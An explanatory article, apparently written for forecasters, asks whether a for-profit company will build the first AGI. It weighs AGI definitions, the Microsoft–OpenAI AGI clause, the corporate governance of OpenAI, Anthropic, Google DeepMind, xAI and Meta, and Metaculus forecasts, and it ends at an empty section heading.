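# Will the first AGI be built by a for-profit company?

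## The forecasting question and what its words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. One of the simplest forecasting questions about who will build the first one is Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021). Metaculus is a website where the public can forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy. The question, which opened on 5 November 2021, is whether the group will be "part of a for-profit corporation", as opposed to a university, a nonprofit, an open-source collaboration or a government programme. Forecasters can change their answers until 31 December 2039, and Metaculus has scheduled the resolution, when it settles the answer, for 31 December 2099. About 125 people have answered, and together they put the chance of "yes" a little under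 90%.

Most of the words in the question's title need defining before a forecast means much. "AGI" has several definitions, which different systems could meet in different years. "First" could mean first to build or first to announce. "Part of" is also ambiguous, because a research group can sit inside a company that a charity partly owns, or work for a company on a government's orders. On the same day, Metaculus opened a companion question about whether the group will be part of a government project, and it also has versions for a nonprofit corporation and a nationalised organisation. The titles don't make the answers mutually exclusive, so if a company's staff built AGI under a government contract, a reasonable judge could answer yes to two of the questions.

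### Three definitions of AGI

The title of the 2021 question leaves AGI undefined, and Metaculus users have two definitions available. The stricter one, from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single unified software system to pass four tests, all of which at least some people can complete. The looser one, for "weakly general" AI, covers tasks that a typical college-educated person would find easy, such as a Turing test at the level of the old Loebner silver prize and a set of pronoun puzzles called the Winograd Schema Challenge. Someone who reads only the for-profit question's title before answering could have either definition in mind, or neither.

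The first of the four strict tests is a Turing test, in which a human judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. This version lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and is "adversarial", meaning that the organisers tell the judges to ask hard questions that will unmask the computer. AI systems have passed much shorter versions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73% of the time. Later work from the same university extended some conversations to fifteen minutes, according to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish experiment, judges finished 36 games with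 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong ones and three undecided, about what guessing would produce, although the researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

A fifteen-minute test is much less demanding than two hours with a hostile judge. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for an AI passing a long, informed, adversarial test was May 2029. That date may reflect laboratories' lack of interest as much as their models' lack of ability, since a laboratory gains little commercially from proving that its model can pass for a person. Bergen himself argues in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

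The second test requires the system to control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. One demonstration is enough. This test looks like the main obstacle. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) does not list assembling a physical kit among the areas in which testers have evaluated GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The areas it lists are reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work.

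The other two tests are written benchmarks from the start of the decade. One is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which the system must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. Leading models have averaged above 90% since 2024. The 75% minimum is harder to meet than it sounds because some subjects have faulty answer keys, so a model can lose marks for correct answers. The last test uses programming problems at the level of a job interview, from a benchmark called APPS. The system must solve 90% of them on its first attempt. Laboratories rarely report APPS scores any more, but it would be surprising if current systems failed, since GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

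Under the strict Metaculus definition, the written tests pose little difficulty, nobody has shown a system passing the full-length conversation test, and the model car task depends on robotics. A single system has to pass all of these tests. AGI Society makes a similar point about Astra, that abilities shown across several AI systems may not all be present in any one of them.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition includes no exam, and its only threshold is the word "most". It is also unclear how much physical work counts. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so on a literal reading, a system that can't do physical work might have trouble reaching "most". People who think AGI is close usually seem to have desk work in mind.

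The third definition comes from a forecasting workshop about whether the US government will lead the project that builds advanced AI. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* sets its threshold at AIR-10, a system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at finding better algorithms and model designs. Speeding up the engineering of large training runs, or the design of chips, does not count. The report proposes a test in which research teams would be randomly assigned to work either for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges who did not know which team was which would then compare the quality of the results. The report acknowledges that this experiment may never happen, in which case a panel of experts would decide from whatever data existed on the pace of research before and after.

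The workshop's organisers rejected some other definitions because they were too vague to forecast. They rejected others, including one from Metaculus and one from OpenAI, because a system could meet them without changing the world very much. AIR-10 has the opposite weakness, since a system could meet it without being able to run a shop or fold a shirt.

These differences affect which organisation gets there first. AIR-10 describes something that happens inside an AI laboratory, so the organisation that reaches it will, almost by definition, be one already doing frontier research or a government that has taken charge of one. A definition that requires a robot will probably take longer to meet, which leaves more time for a state to intervene or for a robotics firm to supply what the AI laboratories lack.

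### Building it and announcing it

A laboratory can finish a model months before it tells anyone. Metaculus's question about timing is about a system that someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced", while its for-profit question is about who is "responsible for developing" the first AGI and doesn't mention an announcement. Metaculus also asks forecasters how many hours the first AGI will have been online before it becomes publicly known, according to historians fifty years later. In October 2025 the median answer from 65 forecasters was 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks, with a range from eleven days to nearly eight months.

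Gaps of this kind already exist between companies' internal and public frontier models. In September 2026, within days of releasing Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. As AGI Society recounts, OpenAI attributed the proposed proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Anyone judging OpenAI's abilities by its public model that week would have underestimated them. Microsoft (2025), describing its new agreement with OpenAI, also listed models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as a separate category with its own rules.

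Most of this ambiguity doesn't affect the question of corporate form. If one company builds AGI in March and another announces its own in May, the answer is "for-profit" either way. The ambiguity matters when the builder and the announcer are different kinds of organization. A government might build AGI in a secret project and never announce it, or it might seize a company's finished system before the public hears of it and present it as a national achievement. In the second case, under the workshop report's rule, the government has not led the project because it acquired the system only after the company had developed it. Metaculus' phrase "responsible for developing" also supports crediting the company, though less clearly.

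### Nobody can declare it

No institution has the authority to rule that AGI has arrived. Individuals made their own claims in the weeks after Astra's release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" and added in an interview that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society noted in its review that neither man named a definition or a test, and Bauschard (2026) pointed out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI had made no official declaration.

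No authority could settle whether a system counted as AGI. ARC Prize, which tests how well systems learn unfamiliar game-like environments, measured Astra at 62.7% on its standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, but it cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues AGI came with the first large language models, which were clumsy but general. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, holds that today's machines do not yet qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. The question of who built the first AGI therefore already has an answer on Agüera y Arcas's view but is still open on Bach's.

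Forecasting platforms deal with this by writing their own rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* had a deadline of 31 July 2026 and included a note that AGI has no agreed definition. Its rules exclude officials speaking in a personal capacity, claims of "superintelligence" that never use the term AGI, and remarks such as "this is practically AGI". Metaculus lets its administrators decide some matters, such as whether a Turing test was designed well enough to count, but their decisions settle only the forecast.

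A commercial contract created the closest thing to an official judge of whether AGI had been achieved. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, under a clause that Willison (2026) traces through the companies' public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's board would decide whether that had happened, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had achieved AGI, even though there was no agreed test for it.

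The charter's definition was too loose for a contract with that much money at stake. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had replaced it with a financial one. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This definition is much easier to use in a contract, but it has little to do with intelligence. A narrow product could meet it by being very profitable, and a brilliant system might not if OpenAI gave it away.

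In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement. According to the terms Microsoft published, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. AGI would also affect less of the partnership than before. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and, if verification came before the end of 2030, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

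The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same list of amended terms. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, under a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause was dead. The inference is a good one, because the published terms no longer tie any right or payment to AGI. If the clause had survived, a panel's verdict would have been an obvious source for Metaculus or anyone else to cite. Without it, historians or a forecasting site's resolution criteria will probably determine which system counts as the first AGI.

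### Companies, nonprofits and governments

A company is for-profit if it may legally pay its profits to its owners, whatever else its charter says. It can lose money for years or declare a public mission and still be for-profit. A public benefit corporation, for example, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Because a for-profit company can pay its owners, it can sell shares to investors who want a claim on future profits. This is a considerable advantage for a project that needs a lot of capital before it earns anything.

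A nonprofit may also charge for its work and end the year with a surplus. It cannot distribute that surplus to the people who control it, so it has no shares to sell and must rely on donations, grants, loans and its own income. Most private universities are nonprofits. A nonprofit can, however, own or control a for-profit company, and a research group inside that company is then "part of a for-profit corporation" even though a nonprofit ultimately controls it.

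Government organisations belong to the state, spend money that a legislature has granted them, answer to officials, and can use legal powers that no private body has. But a government can direct work without employing the people who do it. The workshop report counts a project as government-led if the US government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model, even if a private company does the training. Its scenarios include a consortium of laboratories, a single contractor, a government laboratory, the nationalisation of a company midway through the work, and legal compulsion. In the contractor scenario, the researchers could remain employees of a for-profit company throughout. A forecaster who expects heavy state involvement can therefore answer yes to the Metaculus question.

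### Base rates, conditions and dates

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one at hand. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Choosing the class is hard. The workshop's organisers gave participants data on 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups. The government had led 23% of the past AI developments and 78% of the megaprojects. Training the first AGI could plausibly belong to both groups, so the base rate alone gives a forecaster little more than a starting point.

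A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. The workshop's main forecast, for instance, assumed that AIR-10 would first appear in the United States, and by 2035. It therefore contains no information about what happens if a Chinese group gets there first. To compare such a figure with an unconditional one, a forecaster has to fill in the missing branch:

P(for-profit) = P(for-profit, given US) × P(US) + P(for-profit, given elsewhere) × P(elsewhere)

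As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI comes first in the US, and that the chance of a for-profit developer is 70% if it does and 40% if it does not. The overall chance of a for-profit developer is then (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.4), or 64%. The phrase "the first AGI" also makes the Metaculus question conditional on someone eventually building one.

The current Metaculus estimate for a system that meets the four strict tests is April 2030. Other forecasts vary widely, partly because they use different definitions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean review of AGI forecasts, cites an expert panel whose median is 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed that panel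 in April and May 2026 about AI that beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks for no more than five times the human cost. This demanding definition explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that experts had generally underestimated the pace of progress, and that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated it even more.

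The date matters to the for-profit question because an early arrival favours whoever is ahead now. Participants in the US government workshop said that if AI develops quickly and crosses the threshold without any attention-grabbing event, the government may not act in time to launch its own project.

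## Which leading laboratories count as for-profit

An early AGI would most likely come from one of the laboratories leading in December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the strongest public models, and xAI and Meta also train very large ones. All five do their research inside companies that are allowed to pay profits to their owners. The leading Chinese laboratories are mostly companies too, though their relationship with the state is different. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta are easy to classify, but OpenAI and Anthropic are harder because each has a body, meant to look after the public interest, that picks most or all of its directors.

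### The Delaware public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). The state's General Corporation Law defines a PBC as "a for-profit corporation" meant to produce some public benefit, so both companies are legally for-profit.

Unlike directors of an ordinary Delaware company, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the particular benefit named in the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. Anthropic's benefit, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed with regulators before selling shares to the public, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

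The law does not specify how directors should weigh the three interests. Directors meet their duty if they were well informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and made a decision that at least some people of sound judgement would approve. A board could therefore favour either investors or the public in almost every decision and probably stay within the law.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Directors of a PBC owe no legal duty to the people the stated benefit is meant to help, so those people cannot sue. The stockholders who sue must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together. In a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI, which is unlisted, was worth about $500 billion when it restructured in October 2025, so a lawsuit would have needed stockholders with about $10 billion of shares between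 them. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price, about 24,000 shares would be enough.

A PBC's reporting duty is light. At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement with the board's goals for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, and an assessment of how the company has done. Unless its certificate of incorporation sets stricter rules, the company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it.

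A Delaware public benefit corporation can also drop that status fairly easily. The board proposes an amendment to the certificate of incorporation, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. Until 2020, Delaware required two-thirds. xAI used a similar Nevada form but had dropped it by May 2024, as CNBC reported more than a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to drop the status because of their own arrangements, not the statute.

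### How a capped return worked

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI's company was a capped-profit company under a nonprofit parent. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples for later rounds. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose an investor put in $10 million at the original cap. The most that investor could ever receive was $1 billion. If the stake would have paid $400 million without a cap, the investor kept all of it. If it would have paid $3 billion, the investor received $1 billion and the nonprofit received the other $2 billion. Writing I for the investment and V for what the stake would have paid without a cap:

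Investor receives: min(V, 100 × I)

Nonprofit receives: max(0, V − 100 × I)

The $100 billion test for AGI in OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft matches a hundredfold cap on returns from about $1 billion of early investment.

A cap this high ordinarily has no effect, because very few investments return a hundred times their cost. It matters if the company becomes unprecedentedly valuable, which is roughly what many people expect of the first company to build AGI. In its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26% of them.

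Suppose, for illustration, that all the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but would receive $260 billion with its current 26% stake. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but would now receive only $2.6 trillion. The two arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion. This calculation leaves out a warrant that gives the nonprofit extra shares if the share price rises far enough, which would narrow the gap at high payouts. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who follow the restructuring, sees a similar tradeoff. It regrets the loss of a limit on investors' returns in futures where OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful, but counts it as a benefit that the nonprofit now has a large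 stake and can begin spending sooner.

### OpenAI

OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation and a company called OpenAI Group PBC. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Any shares issued since then will have changed these percentages somewhat.

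The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that level. From a starting valuation of $500 billion, and ignoring new shares, a tenfold rise would value OpenAI at $5 trillion. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Its first tax filing since the restructuring valued its equity at about $140.2 billion at the end of that year, and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at about $26.8 billion. By that count it is the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

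The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock, which only it holds; its 26% stake would not normally be enough. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms that OpenAI accepted in return for the state's agreement not to object to the restructuring. As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The wording does not make the power to remove directors exclusive, so ordinary stockholders might be able to remove one too, though only the Foundation could appoint a replacement.

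The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, amend its governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, create most kinds of new stock that would vote on directors, or otherwise weaken the Class N rights. OpenAI Group therefore can't drop its public benefit purpose with only the usual board proposal and majority vote. The Foundation must also agree, and it must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it does.

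The two states also changed the directors' duties. By default, a PBC's directors balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests in every decision. In its 2025 campaign, Not For Private Gain objected that this was weaker than the rule in OpenAI's earlier company, whose operating agreement put the charitable mission first. The final terms restore that priority for safety and security decisions, in which directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest", according to Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The default rule still applies to all other decisions, such as those about prices, products and fundraising. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes the two kinds of decision, and a decision to train a larger model could plausibly count as either.

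The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to a model or stop its release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings. The company must also supply the Foundation with staff, research and models free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

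California's terms require the company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, while Delaware's PBC statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. California's terms also require senior people from the company to be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly. Delaware law makes that state's attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, so her office describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". A PBC without a nonprofit parent has no public official representing its beneficiaries in this way.

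The weak point is that the two boards have nearly the same members. In mid-2026, all eight of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is therefore mostly a power these people hold over themselves. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Directors who serve on both must take annual training on their separate duties, provided by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

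Delaware and California both required OpenAI to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. In early September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named one. On 9 September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, mentions no seat at the company. If he has none, he meets Delaware's condition, which requires only that two directors stay off the company's board. California's wording, however, requires a "current" nonprofit director in addition to Kolter, which on a strict reading would mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

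People disagree about how much this control is worth. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the company. Kolter later testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. His testimony makes "illusory" too strong, though it doesn't prove that the committee would stop a very profitable release. For classifying OpenAI, the legal power matters more than how often anyone uses it, since a parent company that rarely overrules a subsidiary is still its parent.

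The Foundation could lose this power if its board decides to give up the Class N stock. A public share sale, which OpenAI is reportedly considering for 2027, would be an obvious occasion to change this arrangement. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its powers after such a sale.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. It is a public benefit corporation with five classes of stock, and it has divided control between its founders and a trust.

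The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust has no claim on profits, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would start with one of five board seats and later gain a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that shortly before the share sale the trust had four of seven seats, but one of its four was vacant. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties.

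There are five places for trustees and, in October 2026, four people in them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Those directors have the same balancing duty as the directors of any other PBC. The first pages of Anthropic's filing contain nothing like OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts in matters of safety.

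The founders' power is newer, dating from just before the sale, when Anthropic arranged to issue one Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. It too has no claim on profits, and new stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public stockholders. This is about the only situation in which the public could decide anything. The share disappears if the number of founders in their company stays below three for 90 days.

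The seven founders also own about 240 million shares of ordinary stock each, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Lichtenberg also reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so the founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and just over half of the general vote.

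The trust and the founders check each other on some decisions. Under Delaware's default rule, dropping Anthropic's public benefit status would require the board to propose the change and the stockholders to approve it. The trust chose a majority of the board, while the founders' share is enough to carry or block the stockholders' vote. Unless Anthropic's certificate sets a different rule, neither side could make the change alone. The trust may still be the weaker of the two. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, whose class of stock can vote on certain limited matters, side with them. He expects the founders to largely run the company for as long as their share exists.

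In Anthropic's November 2026 sale, the public bought Class A stock. Each share has one vote, but all the Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. The Associated Press put the base offering at 980 million shares, which is between 5% and 6% of the company on Lichtenberg's figures. Buyers got an ordinary economic interest, with the same rights per share as the founders' Class A stock. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights but no vote. At OpenAI, by contrast, Class N is the stock that gives the nonprofit control. A company that keeps its profits for now is still for-profit if it may pay them out later, so Anthropic can count as for-profit even if, as one of Mowshowitz's headings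 puts it, "There Will Be No Dividends".

The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's power should outlast the founders'. When Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover difficult. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that Anthropic has also planned for someone else acquiring the trust's share, in which case the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. The trust agreement isn't public, so it is hard to judge how secure the trust's position is.

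### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Alphabet's stockholders elect its board, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have kept a little over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet has paid dividends since 2024. No charity or trust controls it. DeepMind's staff have often described their work in terms of science and public benefit, but this does not affect who owns the results.

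xAI has been part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, since February 2026. Musk has long controlled most of SpaceX's votes. Whatever public purpose xAI's founding documents once contained, its researchers now work inside a conventional company.

Meta is a for-profit company that trains its models in-house. Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the votes with a much smaller share of the stock. His control is a serious governance matter, but it doesn't change Meta's for-profit status, since the profits go to stockholders in proportion to their shares.

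### Three readings of "for-profit"

A judge could decide whether the first AGI came from a for-profit company by looking at the legal form of the researchers' employer, who ultimately controls it, or where its profits go.

All five laboratories are for-profit if classified by the legal form of the organization that employs their researchers. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified in the Musk trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected to that description because it ignores the nonprofit's duty to oversee safety, but nobody seems to dispute that the researchers work for the company.

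The answer for OpenAI is different if the test is ultimate control. A nonprofit appoints every director of the company and can veto a change of mission, and two attorneys general insisted on keeping the nonprofit in charge. If OpenAI built the first AGI, one could therefore reasonably say that a nonprofit built it through a subsidiary. The nonprofit and the company share directors, which weakens this argument in practice but does not defeat it, because each shared director also owes a legal duty to the nonprofit and its mission.

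The same argument would be a stretch for Anthropic. The trust elects most of the board, and this power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, but the trust is not a parent organisation. It owns no economic stake in Anthropic and employs none of its researchers. It also leaves the remaining board seats and every general vote to the founders, who are stockholders with large financial interests. A forecasting site's administrators would be unlikely to count Anthropic as a nonprofit project on these grounds.

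Where the profits go suggests that every leading laboratory is for-profit, though OpenAI and Anthropic less completely than the others. On the October 2025 figures, if OpenAI paid out $100, the Foundation would get $26 and private holders would get $74. If Anthropic paid out $100, about $5 would go to a Public Benefit Fund that the company has endowed with stock, and another $8 or so would go to causes the founders choose, if they kept their pledges. This test would have been much harder to apply under OpenAI's old profit caps. If AGI had been hugely profitable, most of the money might have gone to the nonprofit, so someone judging the question in 2024 could not have known the answer until the profits arrived.

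The Metaculus wording, "part of a for-profit corporation", is best read as referring to the employer's legal form, so OpenAI counts. The chance that the judge would go by ultimate control instead calls for only a small adjustment. Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI a 30% chance of building the first AGI and puts the chance of that reading at 10%. The forecaster would then subtract three percentage points from the probability of "yes". If the question asked who controls the first AGI, the adjustment would need to be much larger, up to the full 30 points.

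As of December 2026, the five laboratories compare as follows.

| Laboratory | Legal form | Who chooses the board | Who may receive profits | For-profit by employer's legal form? | For-profit by ultimate control? | For-profit by destination of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | The Foundation (about 26%, plus a warrant), Microsoft (about 27%), employees and other investors (about 47%), as of October 2025 | Yes | Arguably no | Yes, for the most part |
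| Anthropic | Listed Delaware PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' share normally decides the rest | Holders of Class A and Class N stock, including founders, the public, Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund (about 5%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's stockholders, with Page and Brin holding most votes | Alphabet's stockholders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
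| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a conventional company | SpaceX's stockholders, with Musk controlling most votes | SpaceX's stockholders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Meta's stockholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes | Meta's stockholders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

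## What crowds, markets and an expert workshop predict

Most forecasters expect a for-profit company to build the first AGI, which is unsurprising because all five leading laboratories do their research inside for-profit companies. The Metaculus estimate has hardly changed since late 2024, when the median forecast was 90%, based on 118 people. It was 89% or 90% in mid-2025 and 87% in July 2026, the most recent reading, based on 129 forecasters.

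It is hard to tell how much thought lies behind that stability. The number of forecasters grew by only 11 in over a year and a half, during which OpenAI restructured and SpaceX took over xAI. Forecasters also have little reason to update their answers. Metaculus's spot score depends only on a forecaster's answer as of 7 November 2021, two days after the question opened. Other scores reward later updates, but forecasters won't receive them until the question resolves, which could take until 2099.

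Forecasters disagreed more than the median suggests. In late 2024 the mean was 84.7%, about five points below the median, so a minority must have been far more doubtful than the rest. Metaculus's companion question about a nonprofit had a median of 10% but a mean of 18% from 71 forecasters, so a few people gave it quite a high chance. The likely reason is OpenAI, since anyone who counts it as a nonprofit should give a nonprofit at least OpenAI's chance of being first.

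### Why the answers add up to more than 100%

In late 2024, Metaculus had five separate yes-or-no questions about what kind of group would develop the first AGI. The median forecasts were 90% for a for-profit corporation, 12% for a nationalised organisation, 10% for a government project, 10% for a nonprofit and, in December, 3% for a university. The five medians add up to 125%.

Several of the answers can be true together, so that total doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Forecasters are right to count a company working under a government contract in both categories, and a private university or OpenAI could also fit two categories.

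Two of the Metaculus forecasts look inconsistent. The median was 12% for nationalised organisations and 10% for government projects, but an AGI project inside a nationalised organisation would be a government project on almost any reading, so the first outcome can't be more likely than the second. The two questions attracted different groups, of 69 and 90 people, and the ranges around the medians overlap almost entirely. A two-point gap between Metaculus questions of this size is therefore best treated as noise, as are the government figure's later moves to 12% in mid-2025 and 11% in July 2026.

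A different kind of excess appears in Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). "Transformative" usually describes AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In mid-2025 the estimates were:

- For-profit: 76%
- Government: 15%
- Nonprofit: 5%
- Open-source community: 5%
- University: 4%
- Other: 1%

These probabilities add up to 106%. They should add up to 100%, because only one type of group can be first and "other" covers any type not listed. The excess may not be any forecaster's mistake. On this kind of question, Metaculus collects a separate probability for each option and takes the median of each, and the medians may not add up to 100% even when each person's probabilities do. Suppose three people divide their probability among a company, a government and a university as 80/10/10, 80/20/0 and 40/20/40.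 The medians are 80, 20 and 10, which add up to 110%. Scaling the real figures down to total 100% gives about 72% for a for-profit group and 14% for a government.

That is well below the 87–90% on the AGI question. Many people probably think of transformative AI as bigger and later than AGI, which would give governments longer to step in. Having to choose one type from a list may also matter, because a forecaster who expects a company to do the work under government direction can say yes to both AGI questions but has to put that scenario in one place on the list.

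Metaculus users expect governments to get involved. In July 2026, their median date for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" was February 2028, with the middle half of forecasts running from July 2026 to July 2033. Their median date for AGI under the strict definition was November 2030, more than two years after the project's expected launch. Yet the typical forecaster gave an 11% chance that a government project would develop AGI. The two views are compatible if forecasters think companies would build AGI first anyway, or that a government programme would mostly pay companies to do the work.

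### Which company comes first

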